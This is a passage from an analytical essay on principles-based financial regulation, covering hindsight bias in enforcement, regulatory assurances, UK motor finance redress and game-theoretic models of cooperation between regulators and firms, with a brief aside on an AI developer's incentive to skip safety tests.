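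The bank must choose its lending method before it knows which official will judge it or how well that official resists hindsight. The legal scholar Steven Schwarcz argued in *The 'Principles' Paradox* (2008) that someone facing unpredictable liability will probably adopt the most conservative interpretation of a principle. The temptation is strongest for a defendant rich enough to be worth suing, as a large bank usually is. Schwarcz concluded that unless the law protects good-faith judgments, such a firm will act as though it were subject to a rule and, "even worse, an unintended rule".

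For example, some officials might think it prudent to lend to a self-employed applicant with two good years and one bad one, while others might require three good years. The bank cannot tell which view will prevail after a default, so it follows its lawyers' advice to satisfy every official and refuses anyone without three good years. Nobody at the regulator wrote that rule, consulted the public about it or checked whether it excludes people who would have repaid. A rule written deliberately by the regulator would probably have been better, because the regulator would at least have had to consider the applicants being turned away.

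This weakens the economic case for discretion, which depends on the firm's knowledge of its own circumstances. A bank that applies the same cautious policy to everyone does not use that knowledge. Black credited Schwarcz with the idea behind her compliance paradox.

### How the expected penalty changes the decision

Suppose the new lending method is worth 10 million to the bank, after it has set aside enough to compensate any borrowers it harms. The chance of serious harm is 5%, and the penalty if the regulator condemns the bank's choice is 400 million. Let q be the probability that the regulator, once harm has occurred, condemns a choice that was in fact reasonable. The expected penalty is

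0.05 × q × 400 million = 20q million.

If q is 10%, the expected penalty is 2 million and the bank goes ahead. If q is 60%, the expected penalty is 12 million and the bank keeps using payslips, although the method is just as good as before. The bank's decision changes when q passes 50%. In the drawbridge experiment, 24% of students would have hired the operator beforehand, and 58% held the city liable afterwards. If regulators condemned the bank at those rates, the expected penalty would be 4.8 million and 11.6 million respectively, so the bank would go ahead only at the lower rate.

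Condemning reasonable choices also reduces the reward for being careful. Suppose a careless version of the method has a 10% chance of causing harm, and the regulator condemns it 90% of the time when harm occurs. The bank's expected penalty for carelessness is then 36 million. Taking care reduces that penalty by 34 million if q is 10%, but by only 24 million if q is 60%.

The bank's managers may be more cautious than these figures imply, because a manager who receives little of the 10 million could still lose their career over the penalty. Strohmaier and colleagues note that claims against the directors of a bankrupt company can far exceed their insurance.

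Very strong bias can have the opposite effect, as Bigus and Georgiou show with a model of an auditor. In a simple version, investors' expected loss is 100/(1 + x) if the auditor spends x on the audit. The total cost, x + 100/(1 + x), is lowest at 19, when x is 9, so the law sets the standard of care at 9. A judge with hindsight bias underestimates how much the auditor did. If the judge recognises only half of it, the auditor must spend 18 to avoid liability. That is cheaper than spending 9 and facing expected damages of 10, so the auditor does twice as much work as it should. If the judge recognises only 40%, avoiding liability would cost 22.5, so the auditor spends 9 instead and accepts that it will sometimes have to pay damages.

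Training that turned a severely biased judge into a mildly biased one could therefore make auditors more cautious. But this result holds only if damages do no more than compensate investors. Bigus and Georgiou find that auditors remain excessively careful if hindsight also leads judges to see recklessness and award punitive damages. A regulator's fine can likewise far exceed the harm, and a bank that fears such a fine can abandon the new method.

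### When caution or blame is deserved

Regulators want firms to be cautious, and a bank that ignores losses to other people will take too much risk unless it has some fear of penalties. If the 10 million in the example left out 11 million of expected harm to people the bank would never compensate, dropping the method would make society better off.

Using hindsight to make firms cautious discourages the wrong things. A firm that fears hindsight asks how a decision would look after a failure, which may have little to do with how dangerous the decision is. When a lending method fails, the firm looks reckless if the method was unusual, but unlucky if every competitor used it too. Before 2008, banks made some very dangerous decisions that their competitors were also making. A regulator that wants less risk can get it more reliably by announcing a stricter limit in advance.

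Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people judging beforehand may underestimate the likelihood of things that have not yet happened. If so, some of the severity of hindsight would be a correction. In their own case, though, the evidence favoured the city. The river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the previous 60 years, or about 8%, and had never risen as high as the new bridge. For a flood, something would also have had to jam beneath the bridge, so a chance of flooding above 10% was hard to justify.

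An official can also reasonably become more suspicious of a firm after it causes harm. Suppose 80% of banks are careful and have a 5% chance of causing harm, while the other 20% are careless and have a 20% chance. Careful banks that cause harm then make up 4% of all banks, and so do careless banks that cause harm. A bank that has caused harm therefore has a 50% chance of being careless, up from 20% before the harm. This is a good reason to investigate, but the official still needs evidence about the particular bank.

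Firms and officials can also complain of hindsight when others had seen the danger in time. The German payments company Wirecard filed for bankruptcy in June 2020 after allegations of €3.2 billion in accounting fraud. Bigus and Georgiou recount that the *Financial Times* had questioned its accounts in 2015 and published detailed allegations in 2019. When the European Securities and Markets Authority criticised Germany's enforcement bodies for reacting slowly, one of them, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, replied that hindsight bias had distorted the findings, which is a weak defence given that the warnings were published well before the collapse.

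An earlier warning does not always prove negligence, however. In the drawbridge case, a memorandum by the city's disaster commission had described the danger of flooding and recommended that the city consider hiring a winter operator. Everyone in the experiment was told about the memorandum, yet most of those who did not know about the flood still thought hiring the operator would be a waste of money. Large firms receive many warnings about harms that never happen, so an official should look at how the firm handled the warning in question. A bank that tested the warning and recorded its reasons for going ahead has a much better claim to have acted reasonably than one that never read it.

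## How regulators promise not to judge by hindsight

A bank that wants to lend based on applicants' spending records would like assurance beforehand that nobody will condemn the decision merely because it turned out badly. Regulators can give this assurance in several ways. But a British bank answers to supervisors, enforcement staff, a tribunal, an ombudsman who decides customers' complaints, and the courts, and an assurance from one of them rarely binds the others.

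### Published statements

The simplest approach is for the regulator to state that it will judge conduct by what a firm could have foreseen at the time. Black and colleagues record that by 2007 the FSA had accepted that a firm must be able to predict, when it acts, whether it is breaching a principle. The FSA also proposed to ask, before taking enforcement action, whether a reasonable firm that had "applied their mind to the question" would have realised the risks it faced. Black and colleagues doubted that this would give firms the confidence to try different methods. The test also counts against a bank that correctly puts the chance of failure at 5%, even if going ahead was sensible, because the bank has realised the risk. Black and colleagues saw a stronger case for a "due diligence" defence, which would protect a firm that took all reasonable steps to interpret and apply the principle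 in good faith.

In its enforcement guide, the FSA also promised not to apply later, higher standards to earlier conduct, but said that predictability was not a legal test it had to meet before finding a breach. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which replaced the FSA in 2013, gives a similar assurance about its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. An English court may hold a regulator to a sufficiently clear promise, but a promise to be reasonable leaves much open to dispute.

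A firm can game a foreseeability test by not investigating its risks. Regulators therefore also ask what the firm ought to have known. That closes the loophole but makes hindsight possible again, because the official has to imagine what a careful firm would have discovered. Regulators can also stretch the test. When the FSA took action against the building society Nationwide, it relied on the firm's failure to follow a 2004 report on information security that the FSA had never issued as formal guidance.

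### Industry guidance as a shield

In 2006 the FSA proposed to review guidance written by trade associations and confirm what it found acceptable. The FSA would not act against a firm for conduct in line with confirmed guidance. It also would not treat a firm as in breach merely for meeting the principle in some other way.

This protection applies only against the regulator that confirmed the guidance. A customer who lost money through a practice the guidance allowed could still complain to the ombudsman or sue. Parliament can go a little further by requiring courts to take guidance into account. In some money-laundering prosecutions, the court must consider whether the accused followed guidance that the Treasury had approved, though it can still convict.

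Trade associations could game confirmed guidance by writing it leniently, since the firms it protects fund them. The FSA planned no separate duty to consult the public and no cost-benefit analysis, and Black and colleagues worried that narrow self-interest would dominate. They also saw a danger for the associations, which might gradually take over part of the regulator's job while still claiming to speak for the industry. Guidance meant to protect firms also easily becomes a requirement in practice, because a cautious compliance officer has no reason to depart from it.

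### Safe harbours and no-action letters

A safe harbour gives firmer protection. It is a detailed rule attached to a principle, and a firm that does exactly what the rule describes has complied. Black and colleagues thought that a regime as large as the FSA's needed some "fixed points" like this. A safe harbour can bind a tribunal as well as the regulator, provided its wording makes clear that following the rule is enough. But it doesn't protect a firm that does something new. If the rule describes checking payslips, a bank that uses a better method instead could still be found to have breached the principle.

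Precise wording also encourages creative compliance. Since 2000 an American securities rule has protected executives who trade their company's shares under a plan they adopted before they had inside information. Some executives adopted plans shortly before bad news came out, so in 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission required directors and officers to wait, usually at least 90 days, before trading under a new plan.

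A firm with an unusual method can instead ask for a no-action letter. It describes what it intends to do, and the regulator's staff reply that on those facts they would not recommend enforcement. In 2017 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gave its first such letter to Upstart, an online lending company that assessed borrowers partly by their education and employment history. In return, Upstart agreed to share information about its lending decisions. But the letter covered only the method Upstart had described. In 2022 the company asked the bureau to end a later letter so that it could change its model without waiting for staff to review the changes.

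A no-action letter usually binds only the staff who wrote it, not customers, state authorities or other agencies, and even the staff may change their minds. In 2022 staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets, withdrew a letter that had allowed the political betting market PredictIt to operate since 2014. A federal appeals court found in 2023 that the withdrawal was probably arbitrary, so the letter gave some protection. A firm can also describe its plan selectively when it asks for a letter, but it risks losing protection when the missing facts come out.

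### Separating supervisors from enforcers

Separating the officials who decide cases from those who supervise and investigate firms protects firms mainly against officials who judge their own work. A supervisor who missed a problem may want to blame the firm, and an investigator who has spent two years on a case will want it to succeed. In 2005 a tribunal cut the FSA's fine on the insurer Legal & General for its sales of mortgage endowments from £1.1 million to £575,000. After a review that year, the FSA stopped investigators from privately advising the committee that decided its cases.

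None of this commits anyone to a particular result, and separation can make things worse for a firm that has relied on its supervisor's approval. Black and colleagues therefore wanted supervisors to commit to a view of each firm's interpretation, and the enforcement division to support them. They noted that this would be hardest for small firms, which had no supervisor of their own and dealt with the FSA through a call centre. Firms would also have an incentive to describe their plans vaguely to a friendly supervisor in order to get a reassuring remark, so the commitment would need to be in writing and cover stated facts.

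Settlements are another weak point. Most firms would rather settle than fight, and the FSA treated settled cases as precedents. A settlement may reflect what a bank would pay to end the matter more than what the principle required, but other banks' lawyers will still read it as a statement of the law.

### The business judgment rule

Company law has a more developed answer to hindsight. Under Delaware's business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors made a decision on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that it served the company. Shareholders who cannot rebut the presumption lose, however badly the decision turned out. The court mostly examines the process by which the directors decided, which is less vulnerable to outcome bias than judging the merits of the decision.

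The rule does not protect careless directors. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors of Trans Union had been grossly negligent in approving a sale of the company after a two-hour meeting. Boards learned to commission long reports from advisers, some mainly to show that they had sought advice. The rule also does not cover directors who never made a decision. In 2019 the same court let shareholders sue directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had been linked to three deaths, over claims that the board had no system for monitoring food safety.

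A regulator could treat the bank's lending method the same way and ask only whether managers had gathered the facts and honestly weighed them. But Delaware's rule mainly settles disputes between directors and shareholders, who chose to invest and can spread their money across many companies. A borrower who loses a home because of a badly designed lending method has no such protection.

### Why an ombudsman or a court can disagree

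A regulator's promise not to judge by hindsight applies to its own decisions to punish, not to customers' complaints about who should bear a loss, and customers never agreed to it. In Britain the Financial Ombudsman Service decides most such complaints, and its decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. The law requires it to decide what is fair and reasonable in all the circumstances. It considers the law, the regulator's rules and guidance, and good practice at the time, but it doesn't have to follow them. In 2008 the Court of Appeal rejected a challenge by the advisory firm Heather Moor & Edgecomb, holding that an ombudsman may depart from the law if the decision explains why. Black and colleagues had already warned that firms might comply with the FSA's principles "and yet fall foul" of the ombudsman.

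Courts can disagree with the regulator too. Since April 2007 the Consumer Credit Act has allowed them to reopen a loan if the relationship between lender and borrower is unfair. In *Plevin v Paragon* (2014), a borrower had bought loan insurance without knowing that 71.8% of the premium was commission. The Supreme Court found the relationship unfair, even though the FSA's detailed rules did not require the lender to tell her. It treated regulatory standards as relevant but not decisive. Only legislation can take away a customer's right to go to court or give firms a defence that courts must apply. Some AI laws provide such a defence for statements made in good faith.

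### Pensions and payment protection insurance

British firms' first widespread complaints of retrospective regulation concerned personal pensions. From 1988 employees could leave their employers' pension schemes for personal pensions, and salespeople persuaded many to switch who would have been better off staying. In 1994 the Securities and Investments Board, the FSA's predecessor, told firms to review their past sales and compensate customers. Firms protested that it was judging old sales by new standards. The Board answered that firms already had a duty to know their customers and give suitable advice when they made the sales, and that only the method of redress was new.

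That is a good answer on the question of fault, but the amount a firm owed depended on later events that no salesperson could have predicted. This was because the calculation compared the personal pension with the benefits the customer had given up, using figures from the time of the review. Compensation eventually reached nearly £12 billion.

Sales of payment protection insurance, which covers loan repayments if the borrower falls ill or loses a job, led to a direct legal test. In 2010 the FSA told firms to assess complaints about past sales against its principles as well as its detailed sales rules, and to consider contacting customers who had not complained. The British Bankers' Association asked the High Court to overturn these instructions. It argued that Parliament had barred customers from suing over a breach of a principle, so the FSA could not make principles a basis for compensation.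 It also argued that the detailed rules had already settled what sellers had to do, so a principle could not add to them later. Finally, it said the FSA should have used its separate statutory power to set up an industry-wide scheme, which had its own safeguards.

Mr Justice Ouseley rejected all three arguments in April 2011. He held that the principles were the "ever present substrata" to which the FSA had added specific rules, so a rule could apply a principle to one situation without covering everything the principle required. The bar on lawsuits did not prevent an ombudsman from considering the principles when deciding what was fair. The power to create a scheme did not replace the FSA's ordinary power to regulate how firms handled complaints.

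Under the judgment, obeying a detailed rule is a safe harbour only if the regulator has said so. The banks' worry was reasonable, because the FSA published its list of common sales failings years after many of the sales. But the principles had been in force throughout, and some sales were indefensible however the principles were read, such as policies sold to people who could never have claimed on them. The banks did not appeal, and the industry later paid about £38 billion.

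### Motor finance

The current dispute over car loans involves almost every part of the problem. A car dealer often arranges the customer's loan, and the lender pays the dealer a commission. Under a discretionary commission arrangement, the dealer could set the interest rate and earned more when it was higher. According to the FCA's defence in the litigation, *Respondent's Grounds of Response*, about 61% of motor finance agreements between April 2007 and January 2021 included such an arrangement. In March 2019 the FCA reported that commission arrangements might be harming consumers on a "potentially significant scale", and in January 2021 it banned the discretionary kind.

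The ban applied only to new loans, but customers complained about old ones. Lenders had closed 30,000 complaints by June 2023 and rejected 99% of those they received. In January 2024, the ombudsman upheld two complaints. Clydesdale Financial Services challenged one of the decisions, and the High Court held that the ombudsman could find a lender's relationship with a customer unfair "independently of any breach of rule".

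In August 2025 the Supreme Court ruled on three joined appeals and held that dealers did not owe customers a fiduciary duty, a strict duty of loyalty that would have made most hidden commissions unlawful. But it found that one borrower, Marcus Johnson, had an unfair relationship with his lender. The commission on his £6,399 loan was 55% of the total cost of his credit, and the dealer had not told him that it gave the lender first refusal on its customers' loans. The court said that failing to disclose a commission would not always make a relationship unfair, because the test depended heavily on the facts of each case. It ordered the lender to pay Mr Johnson the commission with interest.

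The FCA based a compensation scheme on the ruling. It covers 12.1 million agreements made between April 2007 and November 2024, and the FCA expects it to return £7.5 billion to customers. Lenders must check for a discretionary commission, a tie between dealer and lender, or a high commission (at least 39% of the cost of credit and 10% of the loan). If the customer was not clearly told about one of these, the lender must presume, with limited exceptions, that the relationship was unfair and caused a loss. Customers whose cases most resemble Mr Johnson's get the whole commission back with interest. Most others get the average of the commission and an estimate of what they overpaid, subject to caps.

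No payments under the scheme are due yet. Three lenders and Consumer Voice, a company that helps customers claim compensation, have challenged it, and in July 2026 the Upper Tribunal suspended parts of it. The hearing will run from 16 February to 3 March 2027, as Wraight (2026) reports in *Tribunal extends motor finance challenge hearing to 3 March with redress suspended*. In *Motor finance scheme partially suspended*, the FCA tells lenders to plan for having no scheme. It also makes an unusually precise promise not to take enforcement action against a lender that is up to seven weeks late in telling customers they are owed nothing. On 26 November, the FCA admitted that it had miscategorised some loans when calculating compensation. Wraight (2026), in *FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors and asks Barclays to pause settlement*, puts the average effect at under £10 per agreement.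 The FCA nevertheless asked Barclays to stop making settlement offers while it worked through the problem.

### Is the motor finance scheme retrospective?

Lenders accuse the FCA of reasoning from hindsight. Mercedes-Benz's finance arm says the FCA started from the mistaken view that the car finance arrangements were harmful and was "working backwards" to justify it (Norman, 2026, *FCA 'worked backwards' to justify car finance redress, say lenders*). Barristers at Gough Square Chambers argue in *Responding to the FCA consulation on Motor Finance redress* (2025) that the FCA would not have given firms until January 2021 to abandon discretionary commissions if it had thought the commissions called for redress. The FCA had also said in July 2020 that it had no evidence that prices in the market were inherently too high.

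This is fair evidence that the FCA tolerated the commissions, but weaker evidence that it tolerated hiding them, which is what the scheme compensates. In 2019 the FCA said it was not satisfied that firms were complying with its requirements, and the law on unfair relationships had been in force since 2007. The lenders have a better complaint about the scheme's details. Nobody arranging a loan in 2010 could have known that 39% would become the threshold for a high commission, or that a lender without records of what it told the customer would have to presume it had disclosed too little. A presumption covering millions of loans also fits awkwardly with a test that the Supreme Court said depended on individual facts. The FCA replies that the lenders would face substantial liabilities even without a scheme, because of their own unlawful conduct.

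Volkswagen Financial Services' *Grounds of Review of Rules Establishing Consumer Redress Schemes* separately argues that the FCA has no power to order redress for loans made before April 2014, because consumer lending was not a regulated activity under the relevant Act until then. Even if Volkswagen wins, those borrowers could still go to court over an unfair relationship. The FCA put the earlier loans into a separate scheme so that losing on this point would not undo the scheme for later loans.

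### Reforming the ombudsman

In July 2025 the Treasury proposed requiring the ombudsman to find that a firm had acted fairly and reasonably if it had complied with the relevant FCA rules as the FCA intended them to work. The ombudsman would have to ask for the FCA's view where the meaning of a rule was unclear or a case had consequences for a whole industry. Most complaints would also be subject to an absolute time limit of ten years. Changing the fair-and-reasonable test required legislation because the test is in statute.

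A smaller change took effect in January 2026, when the ombudsman cut the usual interest rate on compensation from 8% to one percentage point above the Bank of England's rate. This makes old mistakes less expensive for firms but does not protect a firm that followed the rules.

The Treasury's plan would remove the mismatch that Black and colleagues had identified, but it would leave two others. Courts could still find a relationship unfair even if the lender had obeyed every rule, as they did in *Plevin*. And where the FCA's standard is a broad principle, a firm would still not know in advance whether its conduct complied. The ombudsman would ask the FCA, which might answer years after the sale and with full knowledge of the harm.

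### Who bears the loss

Anything that protects a firm from a customer's claim leaves the customer with the loss. The ten-year limit would be hardest on people who discover late that someone had concealed a fact from them, as many car buyers did. Under existing law on court claims, the time limit does not run until the customer could have found out.

Consumer Voice argues that the motor finance scheme already protects lenders at customers' expense. One complaint is about the interest rate, which the FCA set at one percentage point above the Bank of England's rate, with a minimum of 3%. Consumer Voice says the FCA knew that its original formula, without the minimum, would undercompensate people who had borrowed at much higher rates. The FCA answers that it added the minimum to address this concern, and that the law allowed it to consider "undue financial strain on firms" when deciding what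 was just. The FCA also questions Consumer Voice's motives, because the company operates for profit and works with a claims law firm. These are reasons to check Consumer Voice's arguments carefully, but they do not show that the interest rate is fair.

Regulators can avoid much of this conflict by treating punishment and compensation separately. In the earlier lending example, the bank had already set aside money for borrowers it might harm, so only the fear of a penalty could deter it. If the regulator promised not to fine the bank for a reasonable decision, that would remove the fear, and the borrowers would still be compensated.

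Shielding the bank from compensation as well would encourage harmful methods. Suppose another method earns the bank 8 million but causes borrowers an expected loss of 12 million. A bank that has to compensate them will reject the method because it would expect to lose 4 million, but a fully shielded bank will adopt it and keep the 8 million.

Compensation can still deter good decisions if firms cannot predict when they will owe it. Volkswagen Financial Services estimates that the scheme could cost it several years of typical profits. A participant in a discussion reported by Finance Connect, a trade group, warned that lenders might leave a market in which "this kind of retrospective action is possible". Lenders show little sign of leaving so far. Motor finance lending grew by 7% in the year to September 2026, according to FCA figures reported by Wraight.

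## How cooperation starts and lasts

A regulator's promises protect a firm only partly, but the two usually have to deal with each other again, which gives both a reason to behave well now. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) builds a model of regulation on this idea and illustrates it with two pollution cases Scholz had investigated in California. In one district, a firm altered its production process and cut its hydrocarbon emissions by more than the legally required equipment would have, at much lower cost. In another, a firm fought a similar rule for years, then installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it at minimal efficiency.

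Scholz roughly estimated that the first district cut pollution by 100 tons a year at an annual cost of $2 million, while the second cut it by at most 75 tons at a cost of $3 million. Both sides did better by cooperating, but even the successful arrangement was precarious. The firm had to develop its new process without formal approval, and the agency had to give tacit consent without knowing how accurate the firm's estimates were. The firm sent formal letters about its progress, which the agency would discuss only unofficially, by phone. If the firm had exaggerated, the agency would have given up the scrubber for very little. If the agency had later insisted on the scrubber anyway, the firm would have paid for both methods.

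### Why a single encounter goes badly

A bank and its regulator have the same problem under a duty to lend prudently. The bank can comply in good faith or evade the duty, and the regulator can be flexible or strict. Suppose these are the bank's payoffs in a single year:

| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Bank complies in good faith | 3 | 0 |
| Bank evades | 5 | 1 |

The bank does best by evading a regulator that gives it the benefit of the doubt. It does worst by complying in good faith under a strict regulator, because it pays for careful lending and still has to argue over technicalities.

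If the two met only once, the bank would evade whether it expected the regulator to cooperate (getting 5 instead of 3) or to be strict (getting 1 instead of 0). The regulator's payoffs follow the same pattern, so it would be strict. Both would then do worse than if they had cooperated, with the bank getting 1 instead of 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

### When good faith pays

Now suppose the regulator and the bank meet every year. The regulator is flexible until it detects evasion, and permanently strict afterwards. Let q be the chance that the regulator detects evasion in the year it happens. Let d be the bank's discount factor, which is the value to the bank of a payoff next year relative to the same payoff now. It is low if the bank badly needs money today or doubts that they will meet again. Scholz put it at about 0.8 for an average industrial company of the early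 1980s.

By evading for one year, the bank gains 5 − 3 = 2. With probability q, it then loses 3 − 1 = 2 in every later year, and that stream of losses is worth 2d/(1 − d) today. Good faith therefore pays when

(5 − 3)(1 − d) ≤ dq(3 − 1),

which simplifies to d ≥ 1/(1 + q).

If the regulator always detects evasion, the bank's discount factor has to be at least 0.5, so even a fairly impatient bank will comply. If the regulator detects it only a quarter of the time, the minimum rises to 0.8, which is about the discount factor of Scholz's average company.

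Scholz favoured a more forgiving strategy called tit for tat, in which the regulator is strict only towards firms that evaded in the previous round. He took it from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in whose computer tournaments it beat more elaborate strategies over about 200 rounds. With the payoffs above, a bank that evades once gains 2, then loses 3 by having to comply for a year under a strict regulator. If the regulator always detects evasion, the bank does at least as well by acting in good faith when d is at least two-thirds.

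Tit for tat works much less well when evasion is hard to see. If the regulator detects a quarter of evasions, the expected loss from evading is at most 0.75 and the gain is 2, so the bank will evade however patient it is. Scholz recognised that uncertainty increases the temptation to cheat. He considered permanent strictness as a response, but objected that a firm on a permanent blacklist has no reason to reform.

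A long penalty that eventually ends avoids most of this difficulty. If the regulator detects a quarter of evasions and stays strict for ten years after each one it finds, the bank needs a discount factor of about 0.82, only slightly above the 0.80 needed under permanent strictness. With a five-year penalty, it needs about 0.93. Regulators can therefore forgive a bank, but they have to wait longer to do so when they miss many evasions.

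### How much trust a first move needs

The bank and the regulator can cooperate without liking each other or sharing any values, as long as they expect to meet again and each can see enough of what the other does.

But the model shows only that cooperation can last. Mutual hostility can last too, because a bank that expects a strict regulator does best by evading, and a regulator that expects evasion does best by being strict. Whether cooperation begins depends on what each side expects of the other at the start, and in particular on whether the bank is optimistic enough.

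Suppose the bank has a discount factor of 0.8 and the regulator always detects evasion. The regulator may be flexible until it sees evasion, or it may always be strict, and the bank doesn't know which. If the regulator is the flexible kind, complying is worth 15 to the bank over the whole relationship and evading is worth 9, so complying gains it 6. If the regulator is always strict, a complying bank learns this after a year and starts evading, having lost 1. The bank should therefore comply if it thinks there is at least a one-in-seven chance that the regulator is the flexible kind.

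This takes so little trust that a bank could think the regulator would probably treat it badly and still find good faith worth trying for a year. The bank needs much more trust if it cares less about the future. With a discount factor of 0.6, it must think there is at least a one in two chance that the regulator is flexible. If the regulator detects only a quarter of evasions, a bank with a discount factor of 0.8 gains nothing by complying even when it knows the regulator is flexible, so any doubt will lead it to evade.

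In Scholz's model, then, a little initial trust is enough where conduct is visible and the relationship will be long, which resolves part of the trust paradox. Black asked for more, since full principles-based regulation needs firms that want to go beyond minimal compliance. Scholz's model allows some of this, because a regulator can ask for more than a firm would do under a purely strict regime. But each further demand makes cooperation less attractive to the firm, and above some level it will prefer to evade.

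Principles also give firms the most freedom over the things regulators find hardest to see. In Axelrod's tournaments, each player knew what the other had just done. But a supervisor may see everything in a bank's loan files and still be unsure whether the bank evaded its duty to lend prudently or interpreted that duty differently.

### False alarms and hidden evasion

That uncertainty causes false alarms as well as missed evasions. Let f be the yearly chance that the regulator wrongly concludes that a bank complying in good faith has evaded. The official who condemns a reasonable lending method because it failed makes this kind of error.

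Good faith now protects the bank less, because it can lose the regulator's cooperation anyway. Continued cooperation is worth 2/(1 − d(1 − f)) more to the bank than hostility, and evading raises the chance of losing that from f to q. Good faith pays when

d ≥ 1/(1 + q − 2f).

The table gives the lowest discount factor at which the bank will comply:

| Evasions detected | No false alarms | 5% a year | 10% a year |
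|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.91 | None | None |

False alarms do little harm when the regulator catches nearly all evasion, but they quickly destroy cooperation when it catches little. Once the chance of a false alarm (f) reaches half the chance of catching evasion (q), no bank has a reason to comply, however patient it is. Even worthwhile cooperation eventually ends. If there is a 5% chance of a false alarm each year, and the regulator stays strict permanently after one, a bank that never evades will keep the regulator's cooperation for only 20 years on average. Promises not to judge by hindsight make false alarms less likely, so if firms believe these promises, they help keep firms honest as well as reassure them.

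One response to hidden evasion is to hire more inspectors, because inspectors who visit often can learn what a firm is really doing. Scholz cites figures showing that the American workplace safety agency, OSHA, which had a reputation for strictness, had one inspector for every 1,515 sites, so an inspector had little chance of knowing any particular firm. Two food inspection agencies that people considered more cooperative had one for every 77 and one for every 63. These are only three agencies, and they differed in many other ways.

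Closer monitoring can also backfire. Firms cooperate partly because the regulator then leaves them alone, so cooperation becomes less worthwhile if an agency gets better at extracting more from cooperative firms but no better at catching evasive ones. In one of Scholz's examples, such a change raised the minimum discount factor for cooperation from 0.67 to 0.92. Letting cooperative firms use cheaper methods that saved them 10% lowered it from 0.67 to 0.23. Both results depend on invented payoffs, but they suggest that a regulator should use new inspection effort to find evasion and be wary of using it to demand more from firms that already comply.

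### Short horizons and very large rewards

A firm cares little about how the regulator will treat it in five years if it is near bankruptcy, expects the regulator to lose its powers, or thinks a new government will rewrite the law. Slow detection also makes future treatment matter less to a firm. If the regulator takes two years to discover what a firm has done, an annual discount factor of 0.8 becomes 0.64 for each round of the game.

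A regulator might find it especially hard to keep a frontier developer cooperating if the developer expects an enormous reward soon. This is an inference from the model, since neither Scholz nor the later research on his ideas studied AI companies. Suppose that skipping a safety test would let the developer release a much stronger AI model before its competitors, so that a year of evasion is worth more than the 5 in the original example. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a regulator that detects a quarter of evasions, evasion becomes the better choice once a year of it is worth more than 7.5. If the regulator detected every evasion, that limit would rise to 21. But if the developer also believes that the next few years will settle which company wins, its discount factor may be much lower. At 0.6, the limit is only 6 even if the regulator detects every evasion.

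The inference depends on the developer's beliefs and leaves out several reasons for restraint. The developer's managers may fear the accident itself, expect customers or investors to punish them, or think that skipping the test would be wrong. Evasion would also no longer bring the reward if a regulator could stop the release. Relying on future goodwill to restrain a company is risky because the company may not expect to need it.

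### When the regulator stops cooperating

Regulators also face temptations. Scholz imagines an agency that can spend $100 per firm on enforcement and finds that it needs only $80 for firms that cooperate. If it always reinvests the savings in more enforcement, then once every firm cooperates, it will be spending the full $100 on each, even though they have all raised their standards. No single firm can escape this by evading, because the agency could then concentrate its resources on that firm, but firms that see what is happening may organise to resist.

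Political pressure can remove a firm's incentive to cooperate by making the regulator's response the same whatever the firm does. In the pollution example, being strict removes 25 tons more pollution than being flexible, whether or not the firm complies. If flexibility earns the agency political support that it values as much as removing 26 tons, the agency will always be flexible and the firm will always evade. Pressure in the other direction, perhaps from campaigners after a well-publicised disaster, can make an agency strict towards every firm, including those with years of good conduct.

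### Escalating sanctions

The regulator in this model can only be flexible or strict, but real regulators usually have more choices. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, argued that they should arrange their sanctions as a pyramid. Officials do most of their work at the base, where they try to persuade the firm to comply. If that fails, they send a warning letter, then seek a civil penalty, then prosecute. At the top, they suspend the firm's licence and finally revoke it. They return to milder measures when the firm starts to comply. Braithwaite and Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, later built a theory called responsive regulation around this pyramid.

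The intermediate steps make the threat believable. A broadcasting regulator whose only real power is to take a television station off the air will hardly ever use it, because neither politicians nor viewers would accept that response to an ordinary breach. The station knows this, so it can commit all but the most serious breaches with little fear of punishment. A regulator that can start with a modest fine can make a threat it might carry out.

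Braithwaite reached nearly the same strategy as Scholz from very different assumptions about people. Scholz assumed that firms care only about costs, while Braithwaite thought that most companies comply with the law most of the time simply because it is the law, although the same executives may calculate more coldly on another occasion. Treating responsible managers as crooks destroys their goodwill, and trusting calculating ones invites exploitation. Persuasion also takes few resources, whereas a mining inspectorate that punishes every violation will spend more time in court than inspecting mines.

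Under this approach, the regulator doesn't need to know in advance which firms are well-intentioned, as it would if it reserved flexible principles for good firms. Officials try persuasion first with every firm and learn from how each one responds. Scholz quotes an estimate by Chester Bowles, who helped run American price controls during the Second World War, that 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would always try to evade it. The remaining 75% would probably comply, but only if the threat to punish the 5% was convincing. These percentages are impressions from Bowles's experience.

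Braithwaite also suggested a pyramid for whole industries. At the base is self-regulation, followed by enforced self-regulation, under which firms write their own rules and the state enforces them. Above that, the state writes the rules, with discretionary punishment at one level and automatic punishment at the top. The framework laws in California and New York are close to enforced self-regulation, although neither state has to approve a developer's framework before it takes effect.

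It is less clear how well pyramids work. When Braithwaite and his colleagues classified 96 Australian regulatory agencies, they found one group that had enormous powers but almost never used them. For example, the central bank could take over other banks. A lawyer described the Broadcasting Tribunal's approach as "regulation by raised eyebrows". Braithwaite called these agencies Benign Big Guns and speculated that they could regulate gently because their powers were so great. He acknowledged that the data could not show whether they achieved their goals. An unused power may be a very effective threat, or firms may have realized that the agency is afraid to use it.

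*Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) describes inspectors who were afraid to act firmly against a nursing home in a large American city. The researchers accompanied the inspection, which followed a paramedic's complaint that two nurses had stood waiting for an ambulance without resuscitating a patient in cardiac arrest. The researchers saw a rat, and the home's records included blank medication sheets that a doctor and a pharmacist had already signed. The inspectors thought the home should probably close, but they responded weakly because a lawyer had recently given them a gruelling time in another case and they did not want to go through it again.

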